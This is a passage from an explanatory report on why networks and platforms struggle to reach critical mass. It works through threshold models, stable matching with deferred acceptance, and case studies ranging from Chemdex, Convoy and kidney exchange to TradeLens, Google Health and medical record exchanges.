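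A launch can also begin in a small niche. If the thousand firms fall into twenty groups of 50, and firms deal only with others in their group, each group has its own threshold of about 15 firms. Fifteen firms in one group can then succeed where 250 scattered across all twenty would fail. Schmalensee thought Facebook's launch, one university at a time, could have come straight from Rohlfs's paper. Rohlfs suspected that the telephone got much of its start from pairs of people who wanted to talk to each other, since a private line between two places was useful before there was any wider network. But growth may stop at the edge of the group, and even a small group can be hard to organise. Rohlfs thought it could be hard to get even six to eight people to agree on a joint purchase, as with the furniture workshops and their lorry of plywood.

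Some participants count for more than others. Suppose one big retailer accounts for 30% of dealings among the firms. Once it joins, membership is worth 45 to the others, and 31% of them join, then 72%, then all. In *Platform Economics* (2011), David Evans calls such participants marquee customers and compares them to the department store that a shopping mall signs up first. But the retailer would be joining an empty network, so it can demand good terms.

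Contracts can remove the need for one side of a network to join before the other. Evans describes MobiTV, which wanted to sell television on mobile phones and needed both a phone company and some television channels. It signed an agreement with the phone company Sprint that applied only if the channels joined, and agreements with the channels that applied only if Sprint joined. Diners Club, an early payment card, also brought both sides together on a small scale, starting with 14 Manhattan restaurants and several hundred cardholders. About a year later it had 330 restaurants and 42,000 cardholders across several cities.

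A tool that is useful even to a single user avoids the threshold, as the last row of the table shows. Meeting reminders, which developers at Microsoft liked, made calendars useful in this way. The owner of a two-sided platform can often start with the side that does not need the other. Google ran its search engine for 23 months before it let advertisers onto its results pages. If both sides are needed from the start, the owner can temporarily act as one of them, as YouTube's founders did when they filled the site with their own videos.

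In the model, a rule that forced all the firms to join at once could end after one period, since every firm would then gain by staying. If the benefit were 90x instead of 150x, the average firm would still gain 30 at full membership, but the firms with costs above 90 would leave as soon as the rule ended, and membership would fall from 100% to 88%, 73%, 58%, 40%, 20% and zero. A permanent mandate, or payments from the firms that gain to those that lose, could keep this network going, but a temporary push could not. Governments and large buyers that impose shared record systems also have to choose between a temporary mandate, a permanent one and payments.

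### Failed starts, slow spread and switching costs

New technologies often spread slowly even when they don't need a critical mass of users. In the standard model of how a product spreads, which Evans summarises, some people try it after hearing about it directly and others copy them. The number of users grows slowly, then faster, then levels off in an S-shaped curve. Word of mouth takes time even for products that work for one person, so an S-curve doesn't prove that a product has a network effect.

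A network growing slowly above its critical mass can look much like one failing below it. In the original model, a network that begins with 30% of the firms grows to only 31% in the next period and 34% in the one after, while one that begins with 27% falls to 26% and then 23%. A survey with a three-point margin of error might miss the difference. The response to a temporary push, such as a free trial, is better evidence. If the product was already spreading slowly, the push makes adoption happen sooner. If the network was stuck below its critical mass, a large enough push changes the level it eventually reaches, and a smaller one has no lasting effect.

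How long an owner should wait is less certain. In *How Long Does a New Platform Have to Ignite or Fizzle*, Evans estimated about 18 to 24 months but called that figure totally subjective.

Switching costs, the costs of leaving one product for another, are a separate brake. They can keep a company on its old invoicing software even though the choice affects no other company, and the company might refuse to move even if every other firm had already done so. Switching costs can also keep a network alive. If firms in the worked model paid once on joining and nothing afterwards, those that joined at 25% would have no reason to leave, and the network would neither grow nor collapse. Schmalensee thinks later economists focused too much on markets like this, such as the one for VHS and Betamax video recorders, where a purchase tied people down for years. He argues that social networks are different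 because people can easily change or use several at once, and that MySpace's early lead did not save it from Facebook.

It can be hard to tell why a network failed, as with the online exchanges for business supplies in the late 1990s. Evans counts more than 1,500 between 1995 and 2001. In 2000 Goldman Sachs predicted that online trade between businesses would reach $4.5 trillion a year by 2005, but most of the exchanges collapsed in the early 2000s. Sellers came slowly and buyers lost interest, so the exchanges may have failed to reach critical mass, but Evans gives two more reasons. Companies already had working relationships with their suppliers, so the exchanges added little, and sellers expected the auctions to push their prices down. A seller who loses money on every auction has no reason to join, however many buyers are there. In Rohlfs's terms, many of the exchanges may not have been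 viable, in which case no launch strategy would have saved them. Evans does not offer his account as a rigorous study, and he found few others.

For the same reason, the high failure rate of platforms is weak evidence about thresholds. Kevin Boudreau, an economist at Northeastern University, writes that most platform ventures fail to take off. But new businesses often fail. Of those that started in the United States in the second quarter of 1998, 61% had closed within five years.

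### What the model leaves out

The example assumes that each of the thousand firms gains equally from every other member, but real firms gain more from some members than from others. A furniture workshop cares about its own mills and customers. A system with 40% of the country's firms may be useless to it without them, while one with 2% may be worth a lot if it includes them. Rohlfs made the same simplification and warned that it might not be realistic.

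The model also has only one network. If two identical networks each attract 25% of the firms, both collapse, though a single network with 50% would include every firm within two periods. This gives competitors a reason to connect their systems, though a weaker one where firms can cheaply join both.

The assumption that firms look only at today's membership is reasonable when they can leave at no cost, since a firm that waits a period loses little. When joining is expensive and hard to undo, firms have to guess how many others will join. Even an empty network would fill at once if every firm expected all the others to join, but it would stay empty if every firm expected nobody to join. A launch announcement or a well-known partner can therefore change the outcome by changing what firms expect, without changing anyone's costs or benefits.

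The last assumption is that costs run evenly from 20 to 100. Suppose instead that 40% of the firms have costs between 20 and 50 and the other 60% have costs between 80 and 100. A network that starts at 35% now grows to 40% and stops, because membership is worth 60 at that point and the next firm's cost is 80. Every firm would be at least 50 ahead if all of them joined, but the owner would see only a network that had grown for a while and levelled off. Ten Kate and Niels point out that an owner learns how users respond near the platform's present size and little about how they would respond far from it. At 40%, this owner could not tell whether the network had run out of interested firms or whether one more push would get it growing again.

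## Matching platforms: enough participants, and enough known about what they want

The thousand firms in the last example gained from every new member, whoever it was. A matching platform pairs particular participants with one another, such as doctors with hospitals, loads with lorries, or people who own a ladder with people who need one. A member benefits only if the right partner has joined and the platform can identify them. The platform therefore has to attract people and get them to reveal what they want in a form it can use. Economists call this second task preference elicitation.

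### What a matching market needs

Alvin Roth, an economist who shared the 2012 Nobel prize for work on matching, helped redesign the markets for new doctors, school places and kidneys. Roth (2008), in *What have we learned from market design?*, drew three conditions for a working market from that experience. It needs thickness, meaning enough potential participants are present at the same time and ready to deal. It must avoid congestion, so that people have time to consider enough alternatives before committing. And it must be safe and simple to take part in, so that nobody does better by dealing outside the market or misstating what they want.

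American hospitals failed to meet each of these conditions in turn. Between 1900 and 1945 they competed for new doctors by hiring earlier and earlier, until some students had jobs almost two years before they graduated. Offers came at scattered times, so a student rarely had several to compare. In 1945 the medical schools agreed to hold back information about students until a fixed date. Everyone was then in the market at the same time, but if a hospital's first choice took a few days to say no, its next choices had already accepted other jobs. Hospitals responded by requiring students to answer offers immediately.

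In the early 1950s the medical associations replaced individual offers with a matching system. After the interviews, students and hospitals ranked each other, and a central office used a fixed procedure to match them from these rankings. The matches were stable, meaning that no student and hospital would both have preferred each other to the partners they got.

Stability mattered a good deal. When regions of the British health service copied the American idea, they had no detailed description of the procedure, so each invented its own. The unstable versions largely failed. In Newcastle and Birmingham, students and senior doctors made private deals beforehand and then listed only each other. The regions differed in other ways, so Roth and John Kagel ran Newcastle's procedure and Edinburgh's stable one in a laboratory with everything else the same. The difference in procedure was enough to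 account for Edinburgh's success and Newcastle's failure.

### Deferred acceptance, step by step

In 1962, David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published the standard method for finding a stable match, and the American doctors' market now uses a modified version of it. Suppose three students are applying to three hospitals with one place each.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
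| Ana | City | Lake | Hill |
| Ben | City | Hill | Lake |
| Cleo | Lake | City | Hill |
| City hospital | Cleo | Ben | Ana |
| Lake hospital | Ana | Cleo | Ben |
| Hill hospital | Ben | Ana | Cleo |

1. Each student applies to their first choice. City gets Ana and Ben, keeps Ben for the moment and turns Ana down. Lake keeps Cleo for the moment.
2. Ana applies to Lake, which prefers her to Cleo and lets Cleo go.
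3. Cleo applies to City, which prefers her to Ben and lets Ben go.
4. Ben applies to Hill, which has nobody and keeps him. Every student now has a place, so the provisional places become final.

Ana ends up at Lake, Ben at Hill and Cleo at City. All three get their second choice, and the result is stable. Ana, for example, would rather be at City, but City prefers Cleo.

The method is called deferred acceptance because hospitals put off their final answer. If they had been forced to commit at once, City would have taken Ben and Lake would have taken Cleo in the first step, leaving Ana with Hill. Ana and Lake would then have preferred each other to their matches. Ana could have avoided this by falsely ranking Lake first, because Lake would have picked her over Cleo. So under immediate acceptance a student has to guess her chances, and an honest list can hurt her. Under deferred acceptance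 Ana loses nothing by trying City first. Roth notes that in simple markets no student can gain by misreporting her preferences. No stable procedure can guarantee the same for hospitals, but in a market as large as the one for doctors, they are very unlikely to gain by misreporting either. Boston redesigned its school admissions mainly to make honest ranking safe.

A computer can run the procedure easily. Even with 1,000 students and 1,000 hospitals, the students can make at most a million applications in total. Filling in the lists is harder. With n students and n hospitals, there are 2n lists of n entries each, or 2n² entries in total, so three students and three hospitals need 18. Longer lists also take more thought per option, because each option has to be compared with more of the others.

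| Options each person ranks | Entries in the whole market | Pairwise comparisons one person needs, at least | Time at 30 seconds a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 3 | 1.5 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 22 | 11 minutes |
| 100 | 20,000 | 525 | 4.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 8,530 | 71 hours |

Few people would put in four hours, let alone 71. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes an experiment by Ben Manning, Gili Rusak and John Horton in which people ranked between 10 and 100 job options. As the lists grew, people's effort levelled off and their choices became less stable. Medical students avoid the problem by ranking only the hospitals that interviewed them, but producing that short list takes weeks of applications and interviews.

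### When a platform can match and when users have to search

Some platforms ask users for rankings, while others let them browse or pick a partner for them after a few questions. *Optimal Matchmaking Strategy in Two-sided Marketplaces* (Shi, 2022) compares these designs by how much communication each needs to reach a good result. That amount depends on whether preferences are easy to describe, by which Shi means that a platform can estimate them well enough from answers to a standard questionnaire.

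| Design | Suits markets where | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Customers search | Providers' preferences are easy to describe | Airbnb, whose hosts mostly want a respectful guest who pays, while guests are picky about homes |
| Providers search | Customers' preferences are easy to describe | Data-entry jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| Both sides search | Neither side's are | Nannies on Care.com |
| The platform matches centrally | Both sides' are | Carpet cleaning, furniture assembly, rides |

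Shi defines ease of description as a probability, d. For providers, it is the chance that the true cost of serving a customer lies within a small tolerance, ε, of the lowest cost consistent with everyone's answers. Costs run from 0 to 1. When customers do the searching, the average number of contacts each one makes will almost certainly be no more than

2 × (1/ε) × (1/d)

with 1/ε rounded up to a whole number. At a tolerance of 0.1, that is 40 contacts if d is 0.5 and 400 if d is 0.05. The important part is 1/d, roughly the number of providers a customer has to approach before one says yes. Shi says the 1/ε comes from assuming that providers start out with no idea what they can charge, so the totals are too high for real markets.

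If neither side is easy to describe, letting only one side search can take far more contacts than letting both search. In Shi's illustration, especially good pairings are rare and no questionnaire reveals them. There are 1,000 people on each side, and a given provider has a 1-in-2,000 chance of being able to serve a given customer unusually cheaply. A given customer has the same chance of especially liking a given provider. One-sided search then takes at least 470 contacts per customer on average. If providers first write to any customers they can serve cheaply, they send about one message for every two customers. Each customer then has to contact only one provider, so the average falls to 1.5 contacts per customer, including the providers' messages.

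Earlier theorists had found that, in the worst case, reaching an exactly stable match may require each person to communicate about as much as if they described their preferences over the whole market. Shi avoids this by assuming that people will accept a partner slightly worse than the best available. In large classes of markets, the communication needed then grows only with the logarithm of the market's size, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same amount.

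A single well-chosen piece of structured input can help a lot. Shi cites Andrey Fradkin's study of Airbnb, where tracking the availability of homes cut hosts' rejections by 59%. Customers whose first request was rejected were 43% to 70% less likely to book anything.

Shi's main analysis assumes that everyone is already on the platform and answers truthfully, neither of which a new platform can take for granted. It therefore helps explain why a platform might burden its users with too much searching or too many questions, but not how the platform gets its first users.

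### Exchanges for business supplies

Chemdex, a website where drug companies and universities could buy laboratory supplies, opened in 1998. In December 2000 its owner, Ventro, announced that it would close Chemdex and another of its exchanges, Promedix. According to Supply & Demand Chain Executive, 2,200 suppliers were by then listing 1.7 million products on Chemdex, which had signed up 37,000 users but never made a profit.

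Ventro's own explanation was a lack of thickness. Its marketing head, Karen Greer, said that the two exchanges "did not reach liquidity at a rate acceptable to us" (quoted in DePalma 2000). Liquidity here means enough trade that a buyer or seller can count on finding a deal, which a catalogue of 1.7 million products does not guarantee. Ventro's chief executive, Perry, blamed the decision to stay independent of the industry. "It was just wrong," he said in eWeek's *Dodging Icebergs*. Without an industry partner, the company had no direct ties to the customers it most wanted.

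The best rival explanation is that buyers didn't need the service. DePalma argued that buyers make routine and repeat purchases based on price and on relationships with suppliers built up over months or years. Evans made much the same point about the exchanges in general. If that is right, Chemdex would have struggled even if every supplier in the industry had joined.

George Day and Adam Fein studied the wider collapse in eight industries. Their figures, reported in Supply House Times, show a drop from about 1,500 exchanges in 2000 to 700 in July 2002. They thought that too many firms had rushed in without finding a niche and had underestimated the established companies. In *Shakeouts in Digital Markets* (2003), they also point out that fast-growing markets commonly lose more than 80% of their firms in a shakeout, whether or not the firms need a critical mass of users.

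Perry's regret about independence has some support. Exostar, an exchange that large aerospace and defence companies set up for themselves, survived, and one of its executives told E-Commerce Times that the founders' commitment to use it had got it going. But Day and Fein found that 43% of independent exchanges in their eight industries survived from April 2000 to July 2002, while the drop from 1,500 to 700 exchanges implies that about 47% of all of them did. The two figures may not cover the same industries, and the total includes the independents, but they aren't evidence that independence was fatal by itself.

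### Borrowing a neighbour's drill

Around 2010 several start-ups wanted neighbours to lend or rent things to each other instead of buying them. The usual example was the power drill, which its owner supposedly uses for about 13 minutes in its lifetime. When Kessler (2015) wrote about them in *Fast Company*, only one of eight such sites, NeighborGoods, was still running. About 42,000 people had signed up, but fewer than 10,000 were active.

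These sites had little trouble attracting members but struggled to get them to make transactions. SnapGoods signed up about 100,000 people, and Neighborrow gained about 2,000 in a week after its founder, Adam Berk, appeared on television. But Berk once failed a challenge from his co-founder to get just three of Neighborrow's thousands of members to complete a transaction.

Some of this was due to a shortage on one side of the market. SnapGoods and NeighborGoods had more people offering things than wanting them, while Share Some Sugar had the reverse problem. Members were probably also too spread out, since a ladder on the other side of a city is no help. Peerby, the most successful site of this kind in 2015, reported 500,000 users and just over 100,000 transactions, or about one for every five users.

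The founders mostly blamed weak demand. Ron Williams of SnapGoods pointed out that a drill costs $30, while renting one for a day costs $15 and might mean a 25-minute trip each way. Renting saves $15 but takes 50 minutes, so it makes sense only for someone who values their time at less than $18 an hour. Williams thought the site's users tended to be too well off for that to be worthwhile.

More members would have shortened the trip. At five minutes there and back, the same $15 saving works out at $180 an hour, and plenty of people would make the trip for that. So Williams's calculation doesn't rule out too few members as the cause. Berk's experience is harder to explain that way, because he tried schools, temples and offices, where people are already close together, and lending didn't work there either. He put the failure down to apathy. People may also be put off by things other than distance,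 such as asking a stranger for a favour or wondering whether the drill will come back, though Berk didn't think trust was the core problem.

### Convoy

Convoy, a Seattle company, matched truck drivers with businesses that had goods to move. Investors valued it at $3.8 billion in April 2022. Eighteen months later it closed its main business and laid off most of its roughly 500 remaining employees.

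Its chief executive, Dan Lewis, explained in a memo to staff, published by GeekWire, that the company had faced "a massive freight recession and a contraction in the capital markets" at the same time, and that both had also hurt potential buyers.

Matching loads with drivers was not Convoy's weak point. A truckload is easy to describe because the driver mainly needs to know what it is, where it is going and when. According to internal figures in FreightWaves' *Death from overfunding*, Convoy matched 98% of its loads automatically, and 94% arrived within half an hour of the appointment. With a service that worked this well, and large shippers and many drivers using it, Convoy had got past the usual cold start.

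Convoy's difficulty was how little it earned on each load. It kept the difference between what the shipper paid and what the driver received, about 18% in 2023. Its revenue had fallen from $800 million in 2021 to a rate of $500 million a year, which left roughly $90 million to cover its other costs. Supply Chain Digest's *What Happened to Push Convoy Under* (2023) put its losses at $10 million a month. If both figures are right, those other costs were about $210 million a year, and Convoy needed nearly $1.2 billion in revenue to break even at that margin. This resembles the small bakery's problem of spreading a fixed cost over too little business.

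Craig Fuller, who runs the trade news service FreightWaves, explains Convoy's failure differently. He estimates that investors had valued it at about ten times what it was worth as a freight broker. When growth stopped, they had little reason to keep it running until it could be sold for a small fraction of that price, and its lenders called in their loans. With cheaper funding, Convoy might have been smaller but survived.

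Another possible explanation is that Convoy's network effect was real but too weak to keep anyone loyal once its discounts stopped. Convoy had hoped that more loads on a route would let it buy transport more cheaply, and early on it offered shippers discounts to build volume. FreightWaves' *Convoy's tech focus may have obscured importance of human element* cites two executives who said that higher volume lowers costs for carriers that combine many customers' small loads. But full truckloads go from one place to another, so one customer's load does less to make the next one cheaper. Shippers could also turn to thousands of other brokers.

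Convoy's software stayed in use after the company closed. The freight forwarder Flexport reportedly paid $16 million for it and opened it to other brokers in 2024. In July 2025 Flexport agreed to sell it, reportedly for nearly $250 million, to DAT, which runs a large listing service for loads. DAT said that nearly 30,000 trucking companies were using it by then. Flexport's chief executive, Ryan Petersen, told FreightWaves, in *Less than 2 years after Flexport bought Convoy's tech stack*, that people questioned the platform's neutrality because Flexport had its own brokerage. In Roth's terms, this was a safety problem, since brokers would have been giving business information to a competitor.

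### Kidney exchange

Kidney exchange in the United States provides much better evidence, because researchers could see what happened both on and off the platforms. Many patients have a relative or friend willing to donate a kidney that the patient's body would reject. Two such patients can swap donors. A national platform can look for swaps across many hospitals. Blood and tissue tests supply most of the information it needs, so hard-to-describe preferences are not much of an obstacle.

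*Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) combined records of every American kidney transplant from 2008 to 2014 with data from the three largest national platforms. It found that 62% of exchange transplants each involved only one hospital and none of those platforms. It estimated that moving these exchanges to an efficient scale would allow 240 to 500 more transplants a year, on top of about 800.

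A simplified case with two blood types shows why hospitals hold back. A type O kidney can go to a patient with type O or type A blood, but an O patient can accept only an O kidney. Pairs with an A patient and an O donor are therefore valuable. They need an exchange only because the patient's immune system rejects that particular donor's tissue. Pairs with an O patient and an A donor are common and hard to place.

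Suppose a hospital has two of the valuable pairs. It can swap their donors and do two transplants itself. If it sends both to a national platform, the platform can combine each with a hard-to-place pair, making four transplants in total. But each pair has only an 80% chance of a match there, so the hospital can expect 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 transplants for its own patients. A hospital that cares only about its patients does better to keep both pairs. The figure of four is idealised. Using a more realistic model, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the two pairs would add just under three transplants, which is still more than the two the hospital can do itself.

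Hospital staff usually give a more mundane reason. Taking part means extra paperwork, more biological tests and fees. The largest platform, the National Kidney Registry, charged about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant. Agarwal and colleagues think these burdens matter too. A transplant is worth more than $1 million to society but brings the hospital only $100,000 to $160,000 in revenue, so a cost that is trivial next to the benefit can still put a hospital off. Patients elsewhere and the insurers who pay for dialysis would gain most from the hospital's participation, but they do not pay for it.

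The records don't support the strongest innocent explanation for in-house exchanges, which is that hospitals arrange them for medical reasons, such as using O kidneys for patients whose immune systems reject almost everything else. In-house exchanges gave 22.8% of O donors' kidneys to patients with other blood types, compared with 6.5% at the National Kidney Registry, and almost none of those in-house recipients were especially hard to match. Donors' ages and other measures of quality were similar. Patients who used a platform spent about two months longer on dialysis, but Agarwal and colleagues attribute that to those patients being harder to match.

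The size of the loss is less certain than its existence. Counting only the O kidneys that clearly went to the wrong patients gives about 250 lost transplants over the seven years, far fewer than 240 to 500 a year. The larger estimate also includes matches that nobody could find because each hospital's pool was too small, and it relies on a model of how many transplants a pool of a given size produces. Agarwal and colleagues also could not reliably estimate how strongly hospitals would respond to better rewards. They propose crediting hospitals for the extra transplants their pairs make possible and paying more of the hospitals' costs of taking part. A mandate to use a national platform could achieve most of the gain, and it would not have to specify one platform because the market is big enough for two or three.

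### eHarmony's long questionnaire

People are sometimes willing to enter a lot of data to join a service. The dating site eHarmony opened in 2000 with a questionnaire far longer than most of its rivals used, and it became one of the best-known dating services in the United States. Chen describes the process in *eHarmony's matching mechanism is useful for other problems too!* New members answered questions about their interests and personality, then received one match every couple of days. Each matched pair went through five or six stages, from set questions to free conversation.

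Chen suggests that the effort was useful because it kept out people who weren't serious. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 single people want to marry and the rest want a pleasant evening. To someone who wants to marry, an introduction to a like-minded person is worth 100 and any other introduction is worth nothing, so a random introduction is worth 30 on average if everyone can join the site without effort. Now add a questionnaire that takes 40 units of effort. People who want a pleasant evening expect only 20 from it, so they stay away. Every introduction is then worth 100 to the remaining members, or 60 after subtracting the effort. That is twice what they got before, although the site has lost 70% of its members.

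Screening members by the effort of joining works only when the effort deters the wrong people more than the right ones, and when who the members are matters more than how many there are. A long form for truckers wouldn't have improved Convoy, because a serious load and a casual one look the same to a driver. Screening also reduces the number of participants. Three hundred serious members may be enough in one city, but if they are spread evenly over fifty cities, each city has only six.

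The questionnaire also helped the platform learn what participants wanted. In dating, neither side's preferences are easy to describe, so Shi's result favours letting both sides search. But how easily people can describe their preferences depends on the questions, and a longer questionnaire tells the platform more. The staged conversation then let the couple find out what the questions had missed. The work was also fairly divided, because the person who filled in the form was the one looking for a partner, whereas Grudin's office workers typed for someone else's benefit.

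It is hard to say how much this contributed to eHarmony's growth. Chen was not a neutral observer and gives no growth figures, and the company also advertised heavily on television. But its success shows that a high participation cost isn't always a defect, and that cutting it could make some platforms worse.

### The platforms that survived

Like Chemdex and SnapGoods, Airbnb and Uber started with no participants. Slee (2018), in *The Rise and Fall of the Sharing Economy*, writes that Uber first got its drivers from limousine companies and only later let amateurs drive. The limousine companies were already in business, so they didn't depend on Uber for income while it looked for passengers. Uber then raised tens of billions of dollars, which could cover many early losses. Gary Cige, who founded the rental site Zilok, told Kessler that Airbnb did well because booking a room there was much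 like booking a hotel. A night's stay is also worth far more than a day's use of a drill, so it can justify more effort from both host and guest.

Shi's distinction doesn't explain which platforms succeeded either. *Matching versus menus* (2022), a post on Roth's blog, contrasts Uber, which can match people without asking them much, with Airbnb, which gives travellers a menu because their wishes are complicated. Both designs suited their markets, and both companies prospered. Convoy's design suited its market just as well, but the company failed.

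Failure rates might show roughly whether needing many participants makes a business riskier. If 43% of independent exchanges survived the 27 months to July 2002, they closed at a rate of about 31% a year. Of the American businesses that started in 1998, 61% had closed within five years, a rate of about 17% a year. The exchanges did much worse, but the dot-com boom collapsed during those 27 months, and many internet companies that needed no critical mass also ran out of money.

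## Shared records between organisations: what failed and what got everyone to join

A hospital that agrees to share patient records with others in its region has to convert its data into a format they can read and keep the data current for as long as the arrangement lasts, and some of the benefit will go to hospitals it competes with. An Airbnb host, by contrast, describes a flat once, and the listing can earn money even if nobody else in the street has one.

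Conversion is slow because every organisation arranges its records in its own way. One hospital keeps "5 mg twice a day" in a single field, while another has separate fields for amount, unit and frequency, and somebody has to decide how each field corresponds to the common format. A common format saves work overall, because 20 hospitals would need 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 links to connect directly to one another and only 20 to connect to a shared system. But the first hospital to connect does its full share of the work and has nobody to exchange records with.

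Gaps also do more damage than in a marketplace, because a buyer needs only one good seller, while someone tracking a container needs data from everyone who handles it. If a container passes through a freight forwarder, two port terminals, a shipping line and a customs office, and each independently has an 80% chance of having joined, the record is complete for 0.8^5, or about 33%, of containers. At 95% each, it is complete for 77%. The importer still needs the old paperwork for the rest, and so pays for two systems.

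### TradeLens

IBM and the Danish shipping company Maersk launched TradeLens in August 2018, according to RTTNews' *IBM, Maersk to discontinue blockchain powered shipping platform TradeLens*. The platform gave cargo owners, shipping lines, ports and customs offices one place to see a shipment's documents and progress. It used a blockchain, a ledger copied across several organisations so that none can change it unnoticed.

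Two of Maersk's biggest rivals, MSC and CMA CGM, finished connecting to TradeLens in October 2020 and agreed to help run its blockchain (IBM, *CMA CGM and MSC Complete TradeLens Integration and Join as Foundation Carriers*, 2020). Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express followed in June 2021 (IBM, *Hapag Lloyd and Ocean Network Express Complete TradeLens Integration*, 2021). Five of the world's largest container lines, including Maersk, had then connected less than three years after the launch.

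On 29 November 2022, Maersk announced the closure of TradeLens, the shipping blockchain platform it had built with IBM. The platform was to shut down by the end of March 2023 (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2022, *Maersk, IBM Discontinue Shipping Blockchain Platform*). Maersk said the platform was viable but had not secured the "full global industry collaboration" it depended on. TradeLens therefore did not achieve the commercial results it needed to continue as a separate business.

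Maersk had an incentive to blame other companies' reluctance when it closed TradeLens, and it did not say who was missing or how much money the product had lost. Its explanation is still plausible, because companies have to keep the old paperwork if the shared record has gaps. But the record may have been good enough, and too few customers may have wanted to pay for it. Cargo owners gained a single view of their shipments with several carriers, while the carriers did much of the work of supplying the data.

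Maersk's ownership may also have deterred other shipping lines, because joining TradeLens meant putting their data on a platform that a competitor had helped to build. Freight brokers had a similar worry about Flexport. MSC and CMA CGM did eventually join, but Maersk's ownership may help to explain why they took two years.

### Google Health

Google Health, which opened in May 2008, tried to have patients assemble the shared record, so hospitals didn't have to agree on anything among themselves. Users could import their medical records, laboratory results, prescriptions and vaccination histories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google to retire Health and PowerMeter products* (2011).

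Google (2011) announced on 24 June that it would retire Google Health on 1 January 2012. Some groups had adopted it, including "tech-savvy patients and their caregivers" and later fitness enthusiasts, but Google had found no way to make it part of millions of people's daily routines. Google gave no user numbers, so the scale of the failure is unclear.

Search Engine Land's *Google Health To Be Shuttered On January 1, 2012* concluded that the service failed because too few people did the "heavy lifting" it required, a concern the site had raised at the launch. Adam Bosworth, who founded the service, thought Google had not worked hard enough to find out what people wanted. AuntMinnie's *Google kills personal health record service* quotes him as saying that Google had basically offered them a place to store data.

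The two explanations fit together. A healthy person seldom looks at old test results, so importing them isn't worth even an hour's work. In the model of a thousand firms, a benefit to lone users could remove a cold-start problem only if it outweighed the burden of joining, and storage was probably worth too little to most people. If more hospitals and pharmacies had sent data automatically, joining would have taken patients less effort, but that might still not have been enough. In the same announcement, Google retired PowerMeter, which showed people their home's energy use, and said it too had not grown as hoped. People's limited interest in looking at their own data may have hurt both products.

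### Regional exchanges for medical records

American regional exchanges approached the same problem through hospitals and doctors. A health information exchange lets a doctor look up what other hospitals and practices have recorded about a patient. Under a 2009 law, the federal government gave more than $600 million to state and community organisations to set up such exchanges.

Julia Adler-Milstein, then at the University of Michigan, surveyed the exchanges roughly every two years. In 2012 her team got answers from 172 of the 221 organisations it approached and found 119 operating exchanges. These connected 30% of hospitals and 10% of outpatient practices, but 74% of the exchanges were struggling to find a sustainable business model, according to HealthExec's *Reaching critical mass*. Her team warned that many could fail when the public money ran out.

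After the federal programme ended, Adler-Milstein's 2014 survey found that the number of exchanges had fallen to 106, the first decline since she began counting. Only half of them reported being financially viable. The University of Michigan's *Promise of shared patient data uncertain* quotes her describing "early signs of a shakeout".

The number of exchanges fell from 119 to 106, or about 6% a year, much slower than the 17% a year at which ordinary new American businesses closed in the figures quoted earlier. New exchanges may have hidden some closures, since the count shows only the net change. Together, the exchanges reached more than a third of American providers in 2014, which looks like growth, though the 2012 figures counted hospitals and practices separately. The grants were meant to get the exchanges started, after which they would pay for themselves. That plan failed, but the exchanges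 did not collapse.

Adler-Milstein's explanation, in Health Data Management's *Number of public HIEs drop, bringing viability into question*, was that "money did not prove to be enough". An exchange also had to find a way to cover its costs, persuade hospitals and doctors to take part, and agree on rules for the data. Hospitals had the same weak incentive as Grudin's office workers, because the hospital that prepares a record does the work while much of the benefit goes to the patient and the next doctor who sees them.

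Jordan Everson and Adler-Milstein studied more than 2,900 hospitals for signs that competition held back the exchange of records. Hospitals using the leading supplier of record software in their area took part in 45% more exchange than those using other suppliers. The gap was 59% where the leader had 20% of the market and 25% where it had 80%. Everson and Adler-Milstein suggest that suppliers in competitive markets make it harder to share records with users of rival software.

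The data can't show motives, but the gap was narrowest where most hospitals used the leader's product. If it came only from the convenience of using the same software as neighbouring hospitals, it should have been widest there. Epic, the largest supplier, was an exception, since hospitals with other software never caught up in the areas it led.

Privacy law may also have held back the exchanges. *Legal Barriers to the Growth of Health Information Exchange* (Mello, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2018) found that several developments over the previous decade had eased the legal barriers, although states still differed in the consent they required from patients. Law therefore explains less of the exchanges' trouble than it might have before.

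Software suppliers were meanwhile building exchanges among their own customers. *Mind the Gap* (2019) estimated that networks restricted to one supplier's customers or one group of affiliated organisations could cover up to a third of patients' moves between providers. The rest would still need an open exchange. Independent doctors in small practices with less common software had the most to lose without one.

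### Getting an insurer's approval electronically

American insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorisation, before an operation, a scan or an expensive drug. Each request involves only one practice and one insurer. But each practice deals with several insurers, and each insurer with thousands of practices, so a connection is worth building for either side only if enough of the other side can use it.

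HIPAA, a 1996 US law, led to standard electronic formats for insurance transactions, including one for prior authorisation called X12N 278. Doctors who sent requests electronically had to use this format, but they could still phone or fax instead. In April 2026, the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid called the format outdated and said that only a minority of health plans used it (CMS, 2026).

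The industry organisation CAQH tracks how insurers and doctors handle such transactions. Its 2025 Index drew on more than 600 provider organisations and health plans, and the plans covered 63% of insured people. CAQH (2025) gives these shares of medical transactions that were fully electronic:

| Transaction | 2023 Index | 2024 Index | 2025 Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting a claim for payment | 98% | 98% | 98% |
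| Checking that a patient has cover | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| Prior authorisation | 31% | 35% | 40% |
| Sending supporting documents | 29% | 32% | 24% |

A trend chart in a presentation by CAQH (2025) appears to show that the share for prior authorisation was 21% in the 2020 Index. That is a gain of about four percentage points a year. At that rate, the share would reach 90% in the late 2030s, though new technologies seldom spread at a constant rate.

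Claims and prior authorisations pass between the same doctors and insurers, often on the same computers, so general backwardness with technology cannot explain the gap between 98% and 40%. Doctors submit claims to get paid, and Medicare has refused most paper claims since the early 2000s. A prior authorisation request only asks for permission, and it often has to include evidence from the patient's notes that the treatment is necessary. These documents are difficult to exchange. The first HIPAA standard for documents that support a claim came only in March 2026, according to *CMS Finalizes Rule Modernizing Electronic Health Care Claims Documentation*, a summary by the law firm Hooper Lundy.

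Insurers and doctors can each blame the other. AHIP (2025), the insurers' trade association, reported that doctors sent 45% of requests for medical services by phone, fax or post, and said that hospitals and doctors must invest too. AHIP is not neutral, but doctors have been slow. In the CAQH survey, 63% of medical plans were still building the connections that the government now requires, while only 20% of providers had started. Another report by CAQH (2025) found that 46% of medical providers named limited knowledge of the new technology as a main obstacle.

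#### The new deadlines

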